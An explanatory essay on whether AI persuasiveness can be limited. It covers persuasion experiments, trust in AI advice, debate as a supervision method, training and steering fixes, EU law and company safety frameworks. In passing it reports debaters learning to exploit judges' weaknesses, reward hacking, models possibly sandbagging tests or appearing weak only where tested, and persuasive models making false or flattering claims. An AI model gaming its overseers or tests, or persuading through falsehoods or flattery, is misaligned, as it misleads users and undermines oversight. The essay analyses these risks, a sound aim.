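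These figures are discouraging for anyone who would limit persuasion by building less intelligent systems. The average effect in the study was 9.4 points. If each tenfold cut in computing power removes 1.6 points, halving that effect would take a cut of nearly a thousandfold, which would ruin the model for most other purposes. Even then, someone could restore part of the loss. Choosing among drafts raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, as much as the older GPT-4o achieved. (The study can't show what happens far above the level of the models it tested, which date from May 2025 or earlier. Among the commercial models, size made no reliable difference.)

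Developers would give up much less by not training models to persuade, since this would take nothing away from explanation or teaching. But it would probably achieve little. The commercial models that beat the debaters needed only written instructions, and the GPT-4o in the feminism experiment wasn't even told to persuade. The 3.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o also suggests that a company can make a model more persuasive while training it for other purposes. To prevent this, developers would have to measure persuasiveness after each round of training and reverse any increase, perhaps losing some of what the training was meant to achieve. The gap does show that persuasiveness can vary a good deal without a change in model size. But the researchers only tried to make models more persuasive, so their results don't show how far a developer could reduce persuasiveness, or what would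 be lost by doing so.

The most persuasive models also tended to be the least accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. However, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

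The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Models that imitated 9,000 highly persuasive conversations became about five points more accurate, without clearly changing in persuasiveness. A developer might therefore remove many of a model's falsehoods without making it much worse at arguing for true claims. That would improve the model's advice but do little to limit its influence.

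### How people listen to AI

Some of AI's influence comes from how people treat it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many thought an AI couldn't really hold an opinion or had a fixed one, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind.

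The participants in the contests with debaters didn't know what they were talking to, so an assistant that openly presents itself as an AI might be somewhat more persuasive than those experiments suggest. Rewriting its arguments wouldn't remove this advantage. A developer might weaken it by having the assistant ask for objections and show that it can change its position, which shouldn't make its explanations worse. But these habits might also make people trust the assistant more.

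People already trust AI advice a good deal. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people questions on subjects such as physics and probability and let them discuss five of the questions with an adviser. Some AI advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. When they didn't, they followed the reliable one 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. In a separate experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%.

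Feedback therefore protects people, but it is hard to provide on a question like Ines's, because if she moves to Toronto, she never learns how the year in Lisbon would have gone. Her assistant's good record on taxes and visas would also add to its influence, and a developer could hardly make it worse at taxes to reduce that influence.

Flattery looks easier to remove, because a system would lose nothing useful without it. But the evidence on how much flattery contributes to persuasion is mixed. Jones and colleagues found that successful persuasion was more closely associated with flattery than with any other tactic. Frantzi and colleagues found that GPT-4o accommodated people's views in nearly every conversation, which affected how people felt about the conversation but was not linked to changes in their opinions.

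### Two debaters and a judge

Limiting persuasive skill might also make AI harder to supervise. One proposed method of supervision is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using models that are now far behind the best, such as GPT-4-Turbo.

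The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. The researchers compared debate to a single adviser, which argued for the correct answer half the time and a wrong one the other half.

| Judges | No help | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% correct | 54% correct | 76% correct |
| Humans | 60% correct | 78% correct | 88% correct |

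They also made the models more persuasive, mainly by having them draft several arguments and use the one that a model without access to the story found most convincing. The judges, which were language models in this part of the study, became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did.

Greater persuasive skill can make an adviser more convincing while making the judge it advises less accurate. For example, a judge might believe an adviser 80% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. If the adviser is right half the time, the judge is correct in 80% of the cases where the adviser is right and 60% of the cases where it is wrong, or 70% overall. If extra skill raises the two rates of belief to 90% and 70%, the judge's accuracy falls to (90 + 30)/2, or 60%.

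In a debate, the judge hears both sides, so their relative strength matters. Let *h* be the strength of the case for the right answer and *d* the strength of the case for the wrong one. The judge picks the right answer with probability

*h*/(*h* + *d*).

Khan and colleagues used a chess rating formula in which the judge is right with probability *h*/(*h* + *d*), where *h* and *d* measure how persuasive the debaters for the right and wrong answers are. If *h* is 2 and *d* is 1, the judge is right 67% of the time. If extra skill triples *h* but only doubles *d*, this rises to 6/(6 + 2), or 75%. In the experiments, debaters did gain more from extra skill when they argued for the right answer, but single advisers gained more when they argued for the wrong one.

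Khan's results are therefore consistent with Hackenburg's. In both Hackenburg studies, a single adviser argued unopposed about policy questions with no agreed answer. Khan's debaters also worked under rules that favored the correct answer. A tool marked which of their quotations came from the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. Khan and colleagues point out that, without the tool, the debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story. They also limited each transcript to 900 words, so neither side could win by writing more.

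Later experiments have had more mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) dropped the hidden text and had people and AI models judge claims about ten unfamiliar developments in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no clear difference. Among the AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this could have been chance.

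Debate has also shown some promise for training models. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), adding a rebuttal turn let a weakened judge nearly match the accuracy achieved with a stronger one. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four kinds of oversight. Debate worked best, but all four worked less well as the supervised system became stronger. Carro and colleagues also mention a study in which debaters trained on mathematics became more accurate but learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

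If debate does work, developers have a reason to keep persuasive skill. When Khan's human judges got a debate wrong, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. A limit that weakened that debater would probably lead to more mistakes. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that models trained to win debates may put persuading the judge above the truth. It proposes that models instead work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check, a method that might depend less on persuasion.

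Debate is less promising for questions of value, because no quotation tool can verify a moral argument. If one assistant argued for Toronto and another for Lisbon, Ines would at least hear about both the care service and the risks to her father's health. But both assistants might assume that a career matters more than she thinks it does. They might also be unevenly matched, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold.

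### Penalising approval of wrong answers

Developers could also try to limit a model's persuasive skill to things that are true. The simplest method is to tell the model to use only accurate claims. Costello and colleagues found that this instruction made GPT-4o much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly any worse at arguing against them. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model was told to promote a theory but didn't, often because it ended up arguing against the theory. In the rest, it kept 64% of its usual persuasive effect. The instruction seems to do little harm to a model's ability to explain things, but it relies on the model correctly identifying which claims are true, and anyone who controls the model's instructions can delete it.

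Developers might try to make the difference more permanent through training. They could give a model questions with known answers, ask people to approve or reject its arguments, and penalise it whenever it won approval for an answer that was provably wrong. As before, *q* is the share of its arguments that are correct, and *s* and *e* are the shares of correct and wrong ones that people approve. Instead of *qs* + (1 − *q*)*e*, the reward would be

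*qs* − (1 − *q*)*e*.

With the earlier figures of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, the new reward is 0.2. If the model learns to make its wrong arguments as convincing as its right ones, the new reward falls to zero, but the ordinary reward rises.

A model's answers are often uncertain. Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 for winning approval for a correct answer and a penalty of 1 for winning approval for a wrong one. If an answer has an estimated probability *c* of being correct, winning approval for it is worth *c* − (1 − *c*) on average, which is positive only when *c* is above 50%. If the penalty is three times as large as the reward, *c* has to be above 75%. The model would therefore score highest by arguing strongly for answers above the threshold and expressing doubt about the rest, as a good adviser might.

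The system would get worse at tasks that require a strong case for something doubtful or false. A tutor sometimes defends a wrong answer so a student can find the mistake, and a debate needs someone to argue the losing side. Advice could suffer too. If the assistant were 70% sure that Ines's father should see a specialist, the larger penalty would train it to say so unconvincingly, even though she should probably take him.

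This is only a sketch so far, and no one has tested it in experiments. The training could use only questions whose answers someone can check, and what the model learns might not carry over to moral questions. A model might also learn to sound unconvincing only on the kinds of question that developers test. Even if the training worked as intended, it might change what the model tends to do without removing its ability to persuade. A system that can tell which of its arguments are wrong and make them dull could probably make them convincing if someone told it to.

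### Keeping a model's own opinions out of its advice

Developers may find it easier to stop a model from steering people towards its own views. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (*Advising or Convincing?*, 2026) put 220 contested questions to six models, on subjects from student debt to whether to report a colleague's mistake. They first made each model choose a side. Then, in fresh conversations, they either asked it to argue for a given side or mentioned which way a user leaned and asked for help thinking the question through.

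All six models could argue for either side at nearly full strength, with almost no sign of which side they favoured. Their own views had more influence when they helped a user think, and this influence was more than four times as large on moral questions as on public policy. It also varied by model. On policy, three models mostly went along with the user, one pushed its own view, and two usually gave no verdict. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that these differences come from training and not from ability, since all six models could set their views aside when asked to. When a reply criticised the user's position, the model failed to mention its own opposing view 85% of the time.

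In the three models they could examine internally, the researchers found a pattern of activity that showed whether the model agreed with the user. When the model disagreed, they pushed that activity in the opposite direction. On moral questions, two of the models moved towards the user's position, while the third barely changed. The same adjustment barely affected how well any of the three argued for a side on request. At full strength, it garbled about half of one model's replies, but at half strength, 96% of that model's replies were intact and it still moved in the same direction.

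The adjustment changes a model's behaviour without reducing its ability to persuade. It would do little harm to the model's explanations or to its arguments on request, at least at half strength, but it could make its advice much less useful. An adjusted assistant would tend to find reasons for whatever Ines already leaned towards. This would keep its own opinions out of her decision, but it might also leave out an objection she needed to hear.

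## Whether a limit could be set and enforced

Even if developers can make a system less persuasive, someone has to set the limit, test whether systems exceed it, and enforce it against companies that ignore it. As of late 2026, the main European rules and the leading AI companies' published policies mostly govern how systems behave and what people use them for, and none of them caps how persuasive a model may be.

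### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans two kinds of manipulation. The first ban covers selling, supplying or using an AI system that works by subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. According to *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, this ban applies only if all its conditions are met. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it must cause significant harm to that person or to others, or be reasonably likely to.

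The second ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Like the first, it applies only if the practice distorts behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm, but it does not require that the person's ability to make an informed decision be impaired. It might apply if a care company's chatbot exploited the age of Ines's father to sell him a ruinous contract.

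Suppose Ines's assistant made her feel guilty about her father's sacrifices until she left for Toronto, and he then fell seriously ill while alone. The harm to him would count, because the Act covers harm to other people. But a regulator would have to show that the guilt impaired her ability to make an informed decision, and that she would otherwise have stayed. It might not have to show that anyone meant to manipulate her. The Act mentions "purposefully" manipulative techniques, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even without intent.

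Changing Ines's values would not by itself break this law. If she came to care less about her father but stayed in Lisbon and looked after him as before, neither ban would apply. The bans also would not apply if a frank and accurate conversation changed her values and she left. Article 5 restricts techniques and uses, so it doesn't limit how persuasive a system a company can sell.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models focuses more on ability. Its safety and security rules, set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), apply to companies with the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these companies must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, hacking, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must also write scenarios of how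 each risk could arise in practice, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). If a company finds a risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk and assess it again.

A company could do this by making its model less persuasive, but it could also filter replies, watch for misuse or restrict access. The code is also voluntary, though Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) notes that companies that don't follow it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, and may face closer scrutiny.

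### Company thresholds

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold in the current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings over the course of people's interactions with it. These changes must also be reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and gives no number for a "substantial" change.

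When a model reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection against theft and requires a review of its safeguards before releasing the model outside the company. The safeguards, which may include further training, monitoring and checks on users, restrict how the model behaves and is used. They don't have to make it less persuasive. The framework treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which someone uses the model to cause harm. The threshold is therefore a poor fit for the case that worried Sam Altman, where a model changes its users' minds without anyone intending it.

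Outsiders have little say in whether a model has exceeded the limit. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework's latest version, describes it as an improvement but criticises it for still relying on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to anyone else.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* made persuasion one of four categories of risk that the company tracked, each rated from "low" to "critical". OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, by which time its recent models had reached "medium", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

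Under the new rules in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk meets five criteria. The ability must have a plausible route to severe harm, and tests must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, impossible for people to cause already without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It concluded that persuasion didn't fit the criteria, without going through them one by one, and argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It would instead rely on rules for its models' behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

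A gradual change in values would rarely meet that definition of severe harm. Millions of people could come to care less about their parents without anyone dying, and the economy might even grow. But value lock-in would be hard to remedy, so persuasion arguably fits the fifth criterion better than the third.

Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company had not even kept persuasion on its list of risks for further research. He had thought including persuasion was one of the best things about the earlier framework, since other companies' frameworks left it out.

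OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian law and the EU code, brought back harmful manipulation as a risk in 2026. OpenAI describes three tiers of ability for hacking, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, but none for manipulation. It says it is at an early stage of working out how to assess manipulation, and that monitoring after release is often more suitable than testing beforehand. Monitoring may work well against organised propaganda, where investigators can look for suspicious accounts. It seems less suited to an assistant that slowly changes the values of ordinary users, because none of those users is misusing the assistant.

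OpenAI has a firmer threshold for hacking. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company prepared stronger safeguards for Astra's release but didn't cap the model's ability. This fits the framework's principle that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability".

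Safeguards also require extra computing, about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. She reports that the company began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 because of Astra's hacking ability, not persuasion.

### Instructions to the models

Companies also write rules for how their models should talk to people. OpenAI promises in its *Model Spec* (2025) not to let its models be used for large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. An earlier version had a more specific rule, listed in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, against helping anyone manipulate political views through targeted messages. OpenAI also commits, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, not to use its own hidden instructions to make its models less objective. Such instructions would be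 an easy way to push millions of users in one direction.

In the January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. Claude must not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. If it would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, or would expect them to be upset to find out, it should suspect that it is manipulating them. Ines's assistant would probably fail this test if it left out the risks to her father's health. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking and to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because Claude talks to so many people.

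These are rules about behaviour, and models don't always follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers, mainly by having each developer's own model judge how well replies followed that developer's rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on average and GPT-4.1 scored 79%, with lower scores on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. Both models are now old, and a judge from the same company may overlook the same faults as the model it judges.

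| Rule | What it limits | Could it hold back a very persuasive model? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Techniques and uses | Only if the system manipulates people and significant harm is likely |
| EU code of practice | Risk, by whatever means the company chooses | Yes, if the company finds the risk unacceptable |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Behaviour and use, once ability is high enough | Yes, until the company considers its safeguards adequate |
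| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Mainly use | In principle, but it sets no level of persuasive ability |
| The *Model Spec* and Claude's constitution | Behaviour, and in OpenAI's case use | No |

### Passing in one evening and failing in a month

A real cap on persuasive ability would need a number. For example, a rule might require that a model trying as hard as it can shift no value on an official list by more than 0.2 standard deviations (SD). Testers might ask volunteers about trade-offs, such as how sure they would have to be that a parent would be well looked after before they moved abroad. If a 20-minute conversation with the model shifted their answers by 0.05 SD compared with those of people who talked about something else, the model would pass, because the shift is only a quarter of the limit.

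Ines talks to her assistant most evenings, though. Suppose every conversation adds another 0.05 SD, and a share *r* of the total effect survives until the next evening. After *n* evenings, the effect is

0.05 × (1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*).

| Share of the effect that fades each day | After 1 evening | After 10 evenings | After 30 evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
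| 10% | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

The model never exceeds the limit if half the effect fades each day, but it does so within ten evenings if a fifth or a tenth fades. Testing a single conversation gives the same result in all three cases.

(Real persuasion would be less regular. An assistant might run out of new arguments, or people might trust it more as they got used to it. Velez and colleagues found that people who heard more hints about basic income didn't shift further, but those were hints of a sentence or two. Nobody has measured *r* for values.)

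Asking the volunteers again two weeks later wouldn't solve the problem. If 10% of the effect faded each day, only about 0.011 SD would be left, and detecting that would take about 120,000 people per group by the 16/*d*² rule of thumb. A month of nightly conversations would produce an effect of 0.48 SD, which would take only about 70 people per group to detect. Long tests might therefore need fewer volunteers, but developers would have to wait for the results. OpenAI already cites its more frequent releases as a reason to rely more on automated tests, and a model could easily be replaced before a year-long test of it was finished.

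The result also depends on how often people use the system. If 10% of the effect fades each day, someone who talked to the same assistant once a week would never move more than about 0.1 SD. The assistant would be within the limit for weekly users and well over it for nightly ones. A regulator could respond by limiting how often people discuss personal decisions with it, but many adults would resent that limit on their use.

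### Which humans and which topics

Instead of choosing a number, a regulator could require that a model be no more persuasive than people, but it would have to decide which people. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, elite debaters were more persuasive than professional canvassers. A model that fell between the two would exceed a limit based on the canvassers but not one based on the debaters.

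The regulator would also have to decide how much time to give each side. Ines might see a careers adviser for three hours in total, but thirty 20-minute conversations with her assistant add up to ten hours. Giving both sides the same time would leave out one of AI's main advantages, its constant availability. But if each gets its usual time, an assistant could fail just because people like talking to it. Usual time still seems better for a rule about values, because Ines's values depend on the total influence on her, not the influence per hour.

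A limit would also have to specify whether it applies to the average across topics or to each topic separately. Suppose testers try 20 topics, and the model shifts values by 0.1 SD on 18 of them and by 1 SD on the other two. The average is 0.19 SD, so the model would meet an average limit of 0.2 SD despite very large effects on two topics. If the limit applies to each topic separately, a harmless model could fail by chance. With 20 independent tests that each have a 5% chance of wrongly failing it, the chance of at least one wrong failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Testers could reduce this by repeating any test that the model failed, but that would take more time and volunteers.

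Even a careful test might underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI treats any single measurement of ability as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. It also lists "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, as a subject for research. A company that uses a threshold to decide when to add safeguards can allow for underestimates by adding them early. A cap is harder to adjust, since lowering it to leave a margin for error would also exclude more systems that are useful.

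### Who decides which values to protect

To enforce a limit, a regulator would have to list the values that AI systems must not weaken. If the list included loyalty to one's family, an assistant would break the rule by helping a woman cut ties with a violent father, just as it would by making another user care less about her family. If the regulator made an exception for good changes, it would be deciding which values AI systems may talk citizens out of. A government might then protect patriotism but not sympathy for its opponents.

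A cap that applied equally to every change would avoid some of this, but someone would still have to choose what to measure. People could also set their own limits. Ines might tell her assistant not to challenge her commitment to her father, much as someone who has given up drinking asks friends not to offer wine. But she might later want the conversation she had ruled out, and she couldn't list everything she cares about in advance.

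The existing rules mostly avoid the question by referring to harm. People with very different values can agree that a ruinous contract or a sabotaged election is harmful. But such rules don't cover changes in values that lead to no recognised harm, and a capability limit is meant partly to prevent those. Even rules about harm can leave much of the judgement to the company. Google DeepMind, for example, itself identifies the high-stakes settings to which its threshold applies. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's survey, some people worried that companies or governments would bias AI, and they might not want either to write the list. Publishing the list and the test questions would at least let outsiders object to them, but it would also help developers train their models to pass the test.

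### Rivals and downloadable models

A developer that limits its model's persuasiveness may lose users to one that doesn't. Suppose two companies have 50 million users each, and their assistants push people's values in opposite directions. An unlimited assistant lastingly changes the values of one user in 100, and a limited one changes those of one in 1,000.

| | Changed by company A | Changed by company B | Net change towards B's side |
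|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has a limit | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| Only A has a limit | 50,000 | 500,000 | 450,000 |
| Only A has a limit, and half its users move to B | 25,000 | 750,000 | 725,000 |
| Both have a limit | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |

A's limit reduces the number of people whose values change, even if half its users leave. But it also gives B a large advantage in shaping society's values. If both assistants pushed users toward the same values, A's limit would reduce the overall change in every case. The worry that restraint gives rivals more influence is therefore strongest when the rival has a different agenda, as a company controlled by a hostile government might.

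Whether users would leave probably depends on how A limits its model. People in the survey by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale disliked being influenced, so they might not leave an assistant that influenced them less. Users would probably leave if the assistant could give only short, slow answers.

Google DeepMind expects its safeguards to protect society only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection. When it decides whether to release a model, it also considers what rival models can already do, since a release adds little risk if an equally capable model with fewer safeguards is already available. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective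 than the rival. This policy covers only the risks that OpenAI tracks, which don't include persuasion.

Such policies are reasonable for each company alone, but they could lower standards across the industry, because the least careful developer would affect what the others consider acceptable. Mowshowitz, by contrast, argues in his essay on the Model Spec that a company should want its own model not to cause harm, whatever the makers of unrestricted models do.

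Downloadable models are harder to control because they run on other people's computers. OpenAI's preferred monitoring doesn't work there, and Google DeepMind notes that anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) may be able to remove its safeguards. This strengthens the case for limiting a model's abilities and not just its behaviour, but users may be able to add a skill the developer left out. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, choosing among a small downloadable model's drafts made it as persuasive as a much larger commercial model.

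A propagandist with a downloaded model still has to get people to listen, which Tadepalli's examples suggest has been difficult. Most people who discuss their family and career with an AI probably use one of a few popular assistants. A limit on those assistants could therefore cover many of the conversations most likely to change values, even if it did nothing to stop a determined propagandist. The companies that run these assistants also have the most to lose from being less useful than their rivals, so they would probably accept a limit more readily if it applied to all of them.

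### Common rules and safer abilities first

Governments could make a limit apply to every developer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for consistent rules on transparency and accountability, and for public institutions that test models before release. It also calls for AI companies to act together to slow progress when safety requires it, with governments changing the incentives and helping to monitor compliance. Its detailed proposals concern hacking, but the same institutions could also test persuasion once they agreed on a test.

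Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests that a rule can work without a precise definition. For example, fraud is illegal even though no law lists every way to commit it. The essay proposes banning or licensing only the most dangerous abilities, and only in models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Few companies can afford such training, so inspectors could watch each one closely, with regular audits during training and perhaps supervisors placed on staff. Companies would also have little reason to cheat, because they would risk severe penalties and could still make large profits from permitted systems.

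However, the essay applies this to AI that can do AI research, and persuasion differs in two ways. It takes much less computing power, so a rule that covered only the largest models would miss some persuasive ones. And if AI persuades mainly by giving people relevant information, a company would find it hard to sell a good assistant without that ability, so it would be more tempted to cheat. The comparison with fraud also seems to fit a ban on manipulation better than a capability limit, because a court can examine what a fraudster did, whereas a capability limit would punish a company for what its model could do.

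Governments could also encourage helpful abilities without banning others. Forethought suggests grants, prizes and purchase commitments for systems good at forecasting, policy analysis, education or ethical deliberation. Better forecasting might help people prepare for more persuasive AI before it arrives. But a system that was excellent at ethical deliberation would probably also be good at changing people's values, so funding it would work against a cap. Supporters of a cap would have to decide whether to exempt such systems from it or deny them funding. The essay also warns that others might retrain permitted models to do forbidden things.

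### Bans in particular settings

Limits on human persuasion usually apply to particular settings. *The Peril of Persuasion in the Big Tech Age*, an essay from Schneier on Security, gives American examples. Advertisers must make truthful claims, political advertisers must identify themselves on television, and a court may cancel a contract if one side abused a position of power to obtain it. None of these rules limits how persuasive a salesperson or politician may be.

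The essay also describes the fear in the 1970s that advertisers were hiding images of sex and death in cigarette smoke and ice cubes. The supposed threat was mostly a hoax, but American regulators declared the technique illegal anyway. The mistake did little damage because it didn't deprive honest advertisers of anything that worked. A mistaken limit on AI's ability to persuade could do far more damage, since people would lose useful advice.

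Jennifer Bard has proposed banning researchers in the United States from using persuasive AI to obtain people's consent to take part in biomedical research (*AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use*, Petrie-Flom Center). A hospital that needs volunteers for a drug trial wants them to say yes, and a frightened patient may find it hard to judge the risks.

Several problems with a general cap are smaller for a rule that covers only recruitment for medical trials. The patient makes one decision, usually within a short period, and regulators can compare the AI with the doctors and nurses who would otherwise explain the trial. Regulators would not have to list protected values, because medical ethics already requires informed and voluntary consent. Ethics committees already review how researchers recruit people, so they could check whether a study uses AI. If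 the rule applied to every hospital, a hospital that followed it would have little reason to fear losing patients to a less careful competitor.

The ban would still need a workable definition of persuasive AI, since even a neutral explanation of a trial can change a patient's mind. Regulators could let an AI answer questions about the procedure and check that the patient has understood the risks, but require that a person handle any discussion of whether to enrol. This would preserve some of the benefit for patients who want more time than a busy doctor can give them. The rule wouldn't cover patients who leave the hospital and ask their own AI assistant whether to take part.
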